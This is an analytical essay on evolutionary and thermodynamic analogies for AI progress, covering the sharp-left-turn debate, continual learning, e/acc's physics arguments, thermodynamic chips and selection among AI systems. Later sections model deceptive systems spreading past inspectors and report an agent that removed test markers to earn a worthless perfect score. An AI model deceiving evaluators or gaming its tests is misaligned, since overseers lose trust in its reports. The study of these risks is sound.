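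Mowshowitz also imagines a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes. Anyone who would find that history reassuring about AI should find the real one at least a little worrying. That is correct as a rule of evidence, but how much to worry depends on whether AI shares the cause of the human jump. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of Pope's explanation, and sure that AI lacks the cause it describes, should give the jump weight only in proportion to the 20 per cent chance that the explanation is wrong.

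### Long chains of reasoning

Current reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Some readers of Pope's essay have suggested that this reasoning is the powerful inner learner he thought nobody would build. If one step of reinforcement learning uses 1,000 chains of 10,000 tokens each, the model produces 10 million tokens of reasoning for a single update to its weights. A token is not the same as a change in a brain, but the ratio is much closer to Pope's billions than to the 10 to 40 he found in earlier research.

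The second half of his explanation still does not apply. When a chain earns a reward, training raises the probability of the tokens in it, so useful steps become more likely in later chains. An animal's genes do not pass on what it saw or worked out during its life. Each chain also starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about the world and human values, while a newborn animal has most of its learning ahead of it.

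### Research by AI systems

Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He thinks these mechanisms differ from the one behind the human jump, and that researchers can study them directly in existing systems. Mowshowitz replies that both mechanisms closely resemble culture, since people work out how to teach others and prepare material for their children to learn from, and AI systems could do the same for their successors.

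The comparison with human culture suits training data, because a model that writes lessons for the next model does roughly what a teacher does. It is a poor guide to research that changes how models work, because culture took off without anyone redesigning the brain. Human history therefore adds little support to the case for fast progress through automated research, which depends on measurements inside AI companies. According to Anthropic, Claude still did none of the company's research with full autonomy in August 2026, so the condition about supervision was not met there either.

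### Learning that ends with the session

Pope's fourth step is true of training but much less true of a model in use. A model that helps an engineer for a day may learn the layout of a large program and the mistakes to avoid in it. But its weights don't change, so this knowledge disappears when the session ends unless something saves it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares this with anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep old memories but cannot form new ones. In this respect, the model resembles the animals in Pope's argument.

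This is the strongest reply to Pope because it accepts his explanation of the human jump and argues that the same cause could operate in AI. If developers suddenly solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, millions of sessions could begin to add to one store of knowledge. The post argues that methods for this may be close. It describes an experiment in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model largely forgot the first language when it learned the second. A version with several sets of weights that kept changing at different speeds did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

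*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) predicts more gradual progress. Models already write notes and summaries for use in later sessions, and they are getting better at using them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) likewise observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text available to a model.

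The size of any jump depends on how much useful learning AI systems still lose. Keeping all of it would make knowledge build up a hundred times faster if they now keep 1 per cent, but only three times faster if they already keep a third. Each improvement in notes and memory files therefore reduces the jump that a later breakthrough could produce.

Forecasts about continual learning differ widely. *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026) reports a small survey in which five of seven AI safety researchers put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50 per cent. Four of six thought the first AI able to do most paid work would more likely than not learn continually.

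### Judging ideas without an answer key

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope explains only part of the human jump. Science needs people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models generate and share ideas well, but Byrnes argues that the public models of the time could not select good ideas or keep building on them to any significant degree without human help.

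His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AI systems can do something similar in chess, where a program can apply the rules and determine who has won, and in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm each step. But people built most of mathematics without proof checkers, by judging whether ideas made sense. They also use this judgement in law, economics and business, where there is no definitive way to check an answer.

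Byrnes dislikes the usual comparison with evolution for much the same reason as Pope. He prefers the lifetime-learning mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code that sets up a learning system. He imagines a designer who gave people their brains and basic drives 100,000 years ago, then left them alone. When she returned, she would find that they had transformed their world without her redesigning them. AI systems, by contrast, have mostly improved because people supplied new data, designs and training methods. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the change from this reliance on people to open-ended learning without outside help. He doubts it will happen in a single training run and allows that it might take a couple of years.

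By November 2026, small experiments had shown parts of this process. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a model with 27 billion weights study its own mistakes in mathematics and write programs that changed its weights without gradient descent. They tested each proposed change on a separate set of problems and kept the best one only if it improved the score. The improved model then wrote the next change. After five rounds, accuracy on problems the process had never used rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent.

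*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger gain of 6.6 percentage points on new problems after one model edited itself. Accuracy rose over eight consecutive sessions. In one family of models, only the largest could improve itself, while the smaller ones either made no edit or damaged themselves.

Both experiments include all three of Byrnes's ingredients, and the changes last. But the models learned which edits to keep from problems with known answers, so the results don't show whether models can keep improving on problems whose answers nobody knows. The gains are also far too small to count as a jump, and Liu still describes the normal language model as "trained once and frozen".

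### One history and three causes

Soares, Pope and Byrnes agree that human abilities grew enormously while the brain changed little. They disagree about the cause, which is the main question under Hesse's causal condition.

| Proposed cause of the human jump | Counterpart in AI | Position in late 2026 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence (Soares) | A model that reasons well far outside its training | Unclear, because nobody has defined the threshold | Sudden gains in many fields at once |
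| Knowledge that outlives the learner (Pope) | Learning that lasts beyond each training step or session | Present in training, partial in use | No human-sized jump from training |
| Generating, judging and accumulating ideas (Byrnes) | Agents that keep extending their own knowledge | Small experiments, with known answers | Growth that continues without new data or designs from people |

Training results so far favour Pope's view. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This is evidence against a hidden jump in that training run, but it doesn't show what would happen if models kept learning after release.

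A company could test this by giving two identical groups of agents the same tasks and computing power for six months. One group would keep everything it learned, in its weights or in notes, and the other would start afresh each session. If lost learning matters little, the first group should gain only a modest lead. If the lead is large but levels off as the agents use up what people already know, that would suggest Pope's cause operates after release. If the lead keeps growing in subjects without answer keys, and without human help, Byrnes is probably right. Soares's account allows for sudden, broad gains even in a new model that starts afresh each session, because the general ability would be in the model itself.

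The company should also check throughout whether the agents still follow instructions and accept shutdown. Soares predicts that they will stop doing so as the agents' skill spreads to new fields. The surveyed researchers were less sure. Eight of nine expected language-model agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected the first highly capable ones to drift far from those goals as a result. Soares wrote in 2022 that he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not name the thresholds, so it is hard to tell whether the models of 2026 have passed them.

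## Thermodynamics as a reason to accelerate AI, from 2022

In 2022 a small group of mostly anonymous writers began to argue on Twitter that physics gives a reason to speed up AI. They called their view effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, one of the founders, wrote as Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a follow-up to the movement's original post, makes a four-step argument that starts with the behaviour of matter and goes on to advice on regulation.

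1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation, and the notes hold that life began this way.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the kind that can do work, and turns more of it into entropy.
3. Evolution, intelligence, companies and states all continue the same process. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
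4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process along, which means developing AI quickly and leaving markets to find uses for it.

### What England showed

England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. It compares how likely molecules are to follow a path from one arrangement to another with how likely they are to retrace it. If the molecules release heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* on the forward path, that path is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as its reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. For a release of 5*kT*, that is about 148 times. The relation holds even while an outside force, such as light or shaking, does work on the molecules.

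Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, use a simple model to show how such a force can steer matter. A particle sits in the middle of three hollows in a row. Suppose the barrier on each side is 10*kT* high. Heat occasionally knocks the particle over one of the barriers, and left and right are equally likely. Now an outside force makes the left hollow and its barrier rise and fall together, so that the barrier varies between 5*kT* and 15*kT*. The particle usually crosses when the barrier is low, and over a full cycle it goes left about 27 times as often as right. When the barrier is lowest, the left hollow is 5*kT* lower than the middle one, so a particle that crosses gives off that much heat as it lands and can't use that heat to climb back.

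In larger systems, other factors matter too. Under some simplifying assumptions, four of them determine whether outcome A is more likely than outcome B.

| Factor | Which outcome it favours, other things equal | Example | Effect on A's chances relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of particle arrangements that count as the outcome | The one with more | Equal | × 1 |
| Chance of returning to the start in the same time | The one with the higher chance, because high barriers slow travel both ways | A's is a hundredth of B's | × 0.01 |
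| Average heat released on the way | The one that releases more | A releases 3*kT* more | × 20 |
| Variation in that heat | The one with less | Equal | × 1 |

In this example A is only a fifth as likely as B, although it releases more heat.

Perunov and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their formula could be useful. Anyone who knew all the chances of return could simulate the whole system instead, and some of the averages depend on events too rare to measure. They dealt with part of the second problem by counting only likely paths. They concluded that, all else being equal, driven matter tends towards arrangements that form by reliably absorbing work and releasing heat.

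A system that has absorbed energy may lose the ability to absorb more. England himself has used the example of a goblet that resonates with a loud note and can shatter, leaving shards that no longer resonate. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which absorbed work changed the system irreversibly but left it less able to absorb more. Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and repeats a referee's objection that a path can be far more likely than its own reversal but still less likely than other paths from the same start. In March 2026, *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* still described the idea as a hypothesis.

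The best evidence for this idea comes from simulations. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* describes a 2017 simulation by Jordan Horowitz and England, in which 25 imaginary chemicals reacted while outside energy boosted some of the reactions. The mixture often settled into ordinary equilibrium, but four times as often as expected, it reached states in which the outside energy drove it harder than in 99 per cent of possible outcomes. England said that such states were not guaranteed to form, and that he was not claiming to explain where life came from. Step 1 of the e/acc argument therefore describes something that can happen in some driven systems, but the notes present it as the known origin of life.

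### From molecules to markets

Organisms and cities take in energy and give off heat, so the physics applies to them literally, as Schrödinger's account of entropy did. It also applies to Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has dissipated energy for at least 300 years without becoming alive or intelligent. The physicist Sara Walker gave this example to Quanta Magazine and argued that living things differ from the storm in how they respond to information. The biologist Jeremy Gunawardena thought the crucial step was the appearance of structures that reproduce and whose properties affect how fast they reproduce.

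In the notes, evolution is a special case of dissipative adaptation. England presents dissipative adaptation as a complement to Darwin's idea. He complained to his old school, Phillips Exeter Academy, about an "echo chamber of exaggerated statements" online.

The comparison is weaker still for companies. In England's theory, an arrangement becomes likely partly because matter released heat while reaching it. A company grows because customers pay more for its products than they cost to make. A company that finds a way to use less electricity usually gains on its competitors, which suggests that markets don't favour whoever dissipates the most energy. The cause that operates in England's theory is missing here, so step 3 fails Hesse's causal condition.

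### From a tendency to a forecast

The word "exponentially" in step 2 comes from Crooks's relation, which compares a path with its reversal. A forecaster comparing two futures for civilisation would also need the other factors in the table, which nobody can calculate for a planet.

The universe as a whole has no outside force driving it, so England's formula for driven systems doesn't cover it. The second law does, but civilisation has no special place in it. A black hole with the mass of the sun has an entropy of about 10⁵⁴ joules per kelvin. Humanity's energy use, released as heat at room temperature, adds roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ joules per kelvin a year. At that rate, matching one such black hole would take nearly 10³⁶ years. If entropy production determined which futures were likely, the growth of civilisation would make little difference.

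The notes also use the supposed tendency to dismiss the risk of "zombie" AI, meaning intelligence without consciousness, on the grounds that it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. That would be true only if consciousness helped a system capture energy, and the notes offer no evidence that it does. A forest fire, for example, captures free energy very quickly without being conscious.

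### From a forecast to a duty

A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines. The doctor explains that it is the "will of the universe" that she should die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, and a tumour obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a healthy organ does, but the woman still has good reason to want treatment. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that what people ought to do does not follow from facts alone.

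Defenders of e/acc can answer that they don't endorse everything that happens. They want life and intelligence to grow, and cancer destroys both. This is a reasonable answer, but it adds the premise that the growth of life and intelligence is good. Step 4 now depends on that premise, which people can accept or reject without knowing any thermodynamics. The premise also needs more detail, because e/acc, as described in the notes, has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and many people who want intelligence to grow would not want AI to replace humanity.

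England told Quanta in 2014 that the origin of life should be "as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill", which happens without anyone's help. If thermodynamics made faster AI equally certain, urging people to accelerate it would be pointless. If people can slow it down, they need a reason other than thermodynamics not to do so.

The best reply is that the physics is meant as orientation, since a movement that works with a natural tendency may achieve more with less effort than one that fights it. But knowing the tendency doesn't settle what the movement should aim for, and people who start from the same physics have reached quite different conclusions. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) uses thermodynamics to argue that the accelerationist path is "mathematically attractive but systemically fragile", though it also describes stagnation as dangerous. The philosopher Barandiaran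 finds that discussions of the ecological crisis often sound fatalistic when they cite the second law, and he argues against that fatalism.

### The case for markets without the physics

Several of the arguments in the notes do not depend on thermodynamics. Regulators work from simple models and incomplete information. Mistakes or corruption at the top of a hierarchy affect everything below, while many independent companies can try different uses of a new technology and copy the ones that work. Economists have made similar arguments against central planning for about a century, and a good deal of historical evidence supports them.

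The notes support the case for variety with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy's companies grow by 10 per cent a year and half by 30 per cent, and all start at the same size. Average growth is 20 per cent at first and 20.8 per cent a year later, because the fast growers then make up more of the economy. If every company grew by 20 per cent, the average would stay the same. The arithmetic is sound and closely related to the Price equation. But "fitness" here means only growth, and a company that dumps its waste in a river may grow faster than one that pays to clean it up.

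*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls e/acc's "blind faith in markets" even more worrying than its faith in technology. The notes' argument for free experimentation is strongest where failures are small and others can learn from them. When a restaurant fails, its owner loses money and the next owner can do better. People who want to slow AI down think some of its failures could harm everyone at once and leave no chance to try again. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how bad the worst failures would be and whether people could recover from them, and the physics of driven matter provides no evidence on either question.

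### Intelligence as keeping options open

In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed another link between entropy and intelligence. On their account, a system behaves intelligently when it acts to keep as many future options open as possible. They wrote this as a "causal entropic force", *F* = *T*∇*S*. Here *S* is the entropy of the paths the system could follow over some period, ∇*S* points in the direction in which *S* rises fastest, and *T* sets the strength of the force.

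For example, a particle in a row of five cells with a wall at each end can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell at each step. Over two steps, it has nine possible paths from the middle cell but only five from an end cell. If all paths count equally, the force pushes the particle towards the middle.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the same rule produced two behaviors that nobody had given the program as goals. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, and one disk used another as a tool to free a third from a tube.

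Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out in the *New Yorker* in 2013 that, despite the name, physicists know of no such force on ordinary matter. A real pole falls over unless a controller works out the possible futures and moves the cart accordingly. They added that intelligent creatures often give up options on purpose. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes, and people marry even though it restricts their choices. The same year, the physicist Hilbert Kappen argued that the force is zero if random noise is equally strong in every state and time moves in discrete steps, because the entropy of future paths is then the same everywhere.

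England derived his result from accepted physics, and it describes paths that matter has already taken. Wissner-Gross and Freer postulated a rule about paths a system might take later, so their rule is better read as a proposal for designing AI than as a discovery about nature. The proposal has some merit, because having more options often helps an agent get whatever it wants. Samuel's checkers program, for example, included mobility in its scoring, but as a means of winning. An agent that valued only its own options might also reduce the options people have.

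### Chips that compute with noise

Verdon later founded Extropic with Trevor McCourt, a former colleague from quantum computing at Google. The company makes chips that use the random motion of electrons to calculate. Its engineering doesn't depend on e/acc, and the chips would be just as useful to someone who wanted AI to develop slowly. They are meant to use less energy for each result, which may even fit poorly with the notes' praise for turning free energy into entropy.

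Ordinary chips use energy to suppress noise so that a 0 never turns into a 1 by accident. Extropic's basic circuit, the pbit, has a voltage that moves randomly between two levels, which stand for 0 and 1. A control voltage sets how much time it spends at each. Engineers connect many pbits so that each one's control voltage depends on its neighbours' values. Together, the pbits form a Boltzmann machine in hardware that uses thermal noise instead of random numbers from a program.

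By late 2026 Extropic had demonstrated the basic circuits, but its largest claims about efficiency still rested on simulations and estimates. Its first chip, X0, dates from early 2025 and could draw samples from simple probability distributions, according to Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware*. Verdon puts the energy savings at about 100 times for niche applications and up to 10,000 times in specific cases in *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, published in Communications of the ACM. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) also gives the higher figure, based on simulations of future chips on small tests.

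Extropic's next chip, Z1, is much larger. *From One to One Billion* (Extropic, 2026) describes a chip that has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 others, and draws less than one watt. By summer 2026 the company had completed the design for manufacture and planned to give customers early access in 2027. On 30 July it announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand production (Extropic, 2026).

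Most AI today uses transformers, the type of network behind language models. Transformers mostly compute by multiplying large tables of numbers, which Z1 isn't built to do. Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) describes a modified transformer that has far fewer connections and splits its work between Z1 and a conventional chip. Extropic estimates that it would use less than a hundredth of the energy of a graphics processor, and calls the work an initial study.

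Normal Computing, which had no part in founding e/acc, also computes with noise. Its method relies on the fact that a stiff spring jiggles less than a loose one at the same temperature. If the spring is four times as stiff, the variance of its position is a quarter as large, so measuring the jiggling gives 1/4, the inverse of 4. In many coupled circuits, the way the voltages fluctuate together gives the inverse of a whole table of numbers, a common calculation that takes a lot of computing power. The company's chip CN101 passed its first test in August 2025. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British agency that funds the project, gives a target of 1,000 times better energy efficiency but says it "remains unclear how far this approach can scale".

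To show a real saving, either company would have to run a useful model on a complete system and measure all the electricity the system used, including what its conventional chips used. It would then have to compare that total with what a graphics processor needs to produce answers of the same quality.

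## Natural selection among competing AI systems, from 1863

The e/acc notes rely on competition between companies to find the best uses of AI. Other writers fear that the same competition will favour AI systems that put themselves first. Their claim is about selection among whole AI systems, whereas the comparison of human evolution with gradient descent is about how a single network acquires its aims in training. AI systems differ from one another, companies copy some and drop others, and new systems resemble the ones kept, so selection among them could be literal, whether or not they count as alive.

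Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a local newspaper in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. He expected machines to evolve until they ruled over people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* takes that line as its starting point. Butler still ended the article by calling for the destruction of every machine.

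### Three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance, and differences in reproductive success that result from the variation. None of these conditions requires DNA or living cells. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" that AI development already meets all three.

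The philosopher Maarten Boudry wrote a reply with his colleague Simon Friederich, and Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* (2025) summarises both sides. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, since GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differ from one another. They also accept that the systems form lines of descent, as when GPT-2 led to GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, and that the market keeps the successful systems and weeds out the rest.

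They disagree with Hendrycks's next step, which is to infer that AI systems will become selfish, deceptive and hungry for power, because natural selection tends to produce such creatures. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had instead offered the reassurance that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct.

Lewontin's conditions imply that traits that get copied more will spread, but they don't specify which traits those are. A wild animal that takes food from a rival often leaves more offspring, which is why selfishness is common in nature. Hesse's causal condition therefore requires evidence that selfishness also gets AI systems copied.

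### Wolves and dogs

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares cases of natural selection using what he calls Darwinian spaces. He places each case on several scales, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how gradually fitness changes when a trait changes. Some cases are only marginal examples of natural selection. The most infectious computer viruses survive, but programmers write them and many never mutate. Successful empires absorb their neighbours but don't produce offspring.

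Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important distinction for AI is how far selection is blind or guided. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and most are friendly because breeders do not let dogs that attack people reproduce. Biologists define domestication as human control over reproduction, so a house cat that roams at night and picks its own mates is only partly domesticated. AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting rival systems without human control. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its developer hurries to retrain it.

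This is a good answer to Hendrycks's inference. Dogs resemble commercial AI systems at least as much as wolves do, and they suggest the opposite conclusion. The fourth of the five questions is meant to bring this out. Boudry adds that domestication never fully tamed farm animals, which still fight for their lives at slaughter because of their wild ancestry. AI systems have no wild ancestors, although language models learn from text written by people, who do have wild ancestors.

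But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and those who selected only for egg-laying got bullying hens. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that people "can act only on external and visible characters" to contrast breeders with nature. This limit is also the weak point in Boudry's own reply, because a dog that bites is easy to identify, but a system that deceives its evaluators well looks honest to them.

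### Pressure on the people who choose

Hendrycks's argument applies even though companies and governments choose their AI systems deliberately, because they choose under pressure from rivals. He expects them to hand more and more decisions to AI and to adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he thinks those agents will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

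Boudry replies that fierce competition between companies need not produce aggressive products. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer as the industry grew. Rival states want powerful AI, but none of them would gain from a system that turned on its makers.

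These examples are strongest for faults that customers find out about, such as those that cause plane crashes. A company whose AI agent hides its mistakes may never learn of them, and if the agent harms only outsiders, the company may have little reason to replace it. Such an agent will then lose out to competitors only if a regulator, a court or a journalist discovers what it did.

Boudry concedes to Hendrycks that if people ever let superintelligent systems compete without supervision, so that the most ruthless survived and reproduced, the systems might well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. He takes an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to build more robots like themselves. Boudry says he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich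 worries about them less than before. The remaining dispute is over whether the people choosing among AI systems will stay in control, and how much they will be able to see.

### How fast a deceptive type would spread

Putting the argument in numbers makes it easier to check. Let the fitness of a type of system be the average number of copies a system of that type leaves in the next generation. If type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of all systems and has fitness *f*ᵢ, the mean fitness is *F* = Σ *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. Suppose every copy is identical to its parent.

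1. In the next generation, type *i* has the share *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*F*.
2. The new mean fitness is therefore Σ *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ²/*F*.
3. Subtracting the old mean leaves (Σ *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ² − *F*²)/*F*. The part in brackets is the variance of fitness, so the mean rises by the variance divided by the mean.

This is a version of Fisher's theorem, which the e/acc notes drew on. It is the Price equation with fitness itself as the trait. Because variance is never negative, mean fitness cannot fall.

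Suppose that half of all systems are honest, with a fitness of 1.0, and half are deceptive, with a fitness of 1.2 because their reports please customers more. Mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the mean rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, reaching 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, after ten generations.

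Detection can reverse this. If inspectors catch a quarter of the deceptive systems in each generation and withdraw them before anyone copies them, the fitness of the deceptive type falls to 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

| Deceptive systems caught | Their fitness | Their share after 1 generation | After 10 generations | First rise in mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 55% | 86% | 0.009 |
| A quarter | 0.9 | 47% | 26% | 0.003 |
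| Half | 0.6 | 38% | 0.6% | 0.050 |

Mean fitness rises in every row, whether deception is spreading or dying out, because fitness measures only copying.

In this example, deception declines if inspectors catch more than one-sixth of deceptive systems. False alarms raise that threshold. If inspectors also withdraw 10 per cent of honest systems by mistake, they must catch more than a quarter of the deceptive ones, because catching exactly a quarter leaves both types with a fitness of 0.9. Inspection can also favour better liars. Suppose there are no false alarms, but one system in a thousand deceives so carefully that nobody ever catches it, and the extra care lowers its fitness to 1.1. Systems of this type would still outnumber the honest ones after 73 generations, or about 12 years if a generation lasts two months.

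The figures 1.0 and 1.2 are invented. To get real ones, somebody would have to audit many systems for deception and count the successors, deployments or copies each one led to. If the audited level of deception correlated with the number of copies, the Price equation would give how fast deception was spreading.

### When AI systems design their successors

Real offspring differ from their parents, so the second term of the Price equation is no longer zero. In biology this term usually lowers fitness, because most mutations do harm. As a result, evolution doesn't always settle on the fittest design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a formula for such cases. With two traits, a population on a peak of fitness 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation multiplies by about 3.8 per generation, because so many offspring fall off the peak. A population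 on a peak of fitness 5 that is ten times as wide multiplies by about 4.5, so it outcompetes the first. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, thinks AI evolution will differ from biological evolution in two main ways. DNA changes in small, random, roughly reversible steps, while an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. People also decide which AI systems get computing power. Harris therefore replaces the random walk of mutations with a tree that branches at every redesign and never returns to an earlier program. Each program designs various successors with fixed probabilities that people cannot control. People do control fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to a program's descendants.

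In such a tree, fitness need not rise. If each program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, there are no variants to select among and fitness falls forever. A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descent, which Harris measures by its average growth factor per generation. For example, if a program has fitness 1.5 but all its descendants have 0.9, its line shrinks to 58 per cent of its starting size in ten generations, while the line of a program with fitness 1.0 whose descendants have 1.1 grows to 2.4 times its starting size.

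Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest value any program can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Locked copies of a good program keep multiplying even if everything else it designs fails. A company could come close to this by continuing to run unmodified copies of its best models.

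If each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, this guarantees only that long-run growth stays above η times the maximum. With η at 0.1, the floor would be a tenth of the maximum. If fitness has no upper limit, locking can also fail, because a new program may outgrow all the locked copies so far even though most of its own successors are useless.

Harris then supposes that a system's fitness is the sum of a part from real capability and a part from deceiving evaluators, and that successors inherit the two independently. Under locking and limited fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 1.0 and deception up to 0.2, the population's fitness approaches 1.2. Harris assumes that deception increases fitness, as in the example of honest and deceptive systems. The theorem implies that gains in capability do not crowd deception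 out, and that deliberate design alone does not protect against it.

If usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit, expected usefulness settles at its level for maximum fitness. But if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, rare failures could outweigh everything else, even when average fitness is high.

Harris tentatively advises allocating computing power by automatic tests of performance instead of human judgement. Systems might still game the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. A case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, shows how limited this remedy is. Lo and Zhao (2026) recount in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that one agent got a perfect but worthless score, without having to fool a human evaluator, by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use.

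The model leaves out communication between systems, the merging of code from different lines, and any change in how people respond. It also describes a future in which AI systems do the designing, but people still led most of the research at Anthropic in August 2026.

### Four models with other assumptions

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) appeared in the same month as Harris's paper and uses simulation. Three papers with mathematical models followed in November, all co-written by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One is *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, and another is the comparison of kinds of adaptation that describes the Darwin Gödel Machine. The third, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), models agents that must choose between finishing a task and obeying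 a rule.

| Model | What a system passes on | What decides how much people copy it | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eicher | A set of beliefs, with random swaps in some runs | Its score on an alignment test | Beliefs that score well, some of them harmful |
| *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* | A tendency to help people | Its earnings, and who restores it after a failure | Some helpfulness, if people restore helpful systems first |
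| Brennan and colleagues | A way of dividing copies between task and rule | Rewards that all copies face together | The division that the environment rewards |
| Lo and Zhao | A behaviour that may improve by learning or search | Success in a changed environment | The best behaviour, after a delay |

In the simulation, each belief has a signal (how well it scores on the test) and a value (how much good or harm it does). A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm, even though nothing in the simulation plans or lies. If signal and value have correlation ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25 per cent when ρ is zero, about 17 per cent when it is 0.5 and 10 per cent when it is 0.8.

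With ρ at zero, selection on test scores raised the deceptive share from 25 to about 35 per cent on average. Stronger selection on the same test made populations settle sooner but hardly changed where they ended up. A second set of runs drew beliefs from three clusters, with only 10 per cent from the deceptive one, and ended with a deceptive share of 32 per cent. Not all of this increase came from selection, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also score well and do harm.

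Eicher also tried several remedies. Gradually improving the match between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, when done alone, reduced the models' average value. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised the average value and left test scores about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

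### Helpfulness as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* returns to Butler's hope that dependence would make machines kind. Suppose a system that helps people gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to multiply. Dependence alone then doesn't favour kindness, because a thriving human population benefits every AI system, including those that do nothing for it, while only the helpful ones give up resources.

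Helpful systems can gain an advantage after a shared failure. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all, and people may restore the helpful copies first. Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each generation, *f* the share of a model's copies that help, and *c* the fraction by which helping reduces a copy's growth. If people restore only helpful copies and no system can restore itself, the model's long-run growth rate is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*), plus a constant. This rate is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*. If *p* is 2 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, selection favours models in which 20 per cent of copies help.

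With the same figures, that share falls to zero if people identify helpful copies correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time. However accurate people are, it also falls to zero once an AI system can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it. Checking may die out too, because the people who check AI systems do the work while others share the benefits. Part of Butler's hope survives. In the model, AI systems that cannot recover without people cannot drive the human population to zero, because as people became scarce, the next failures would reduce the number of AI systems as well.

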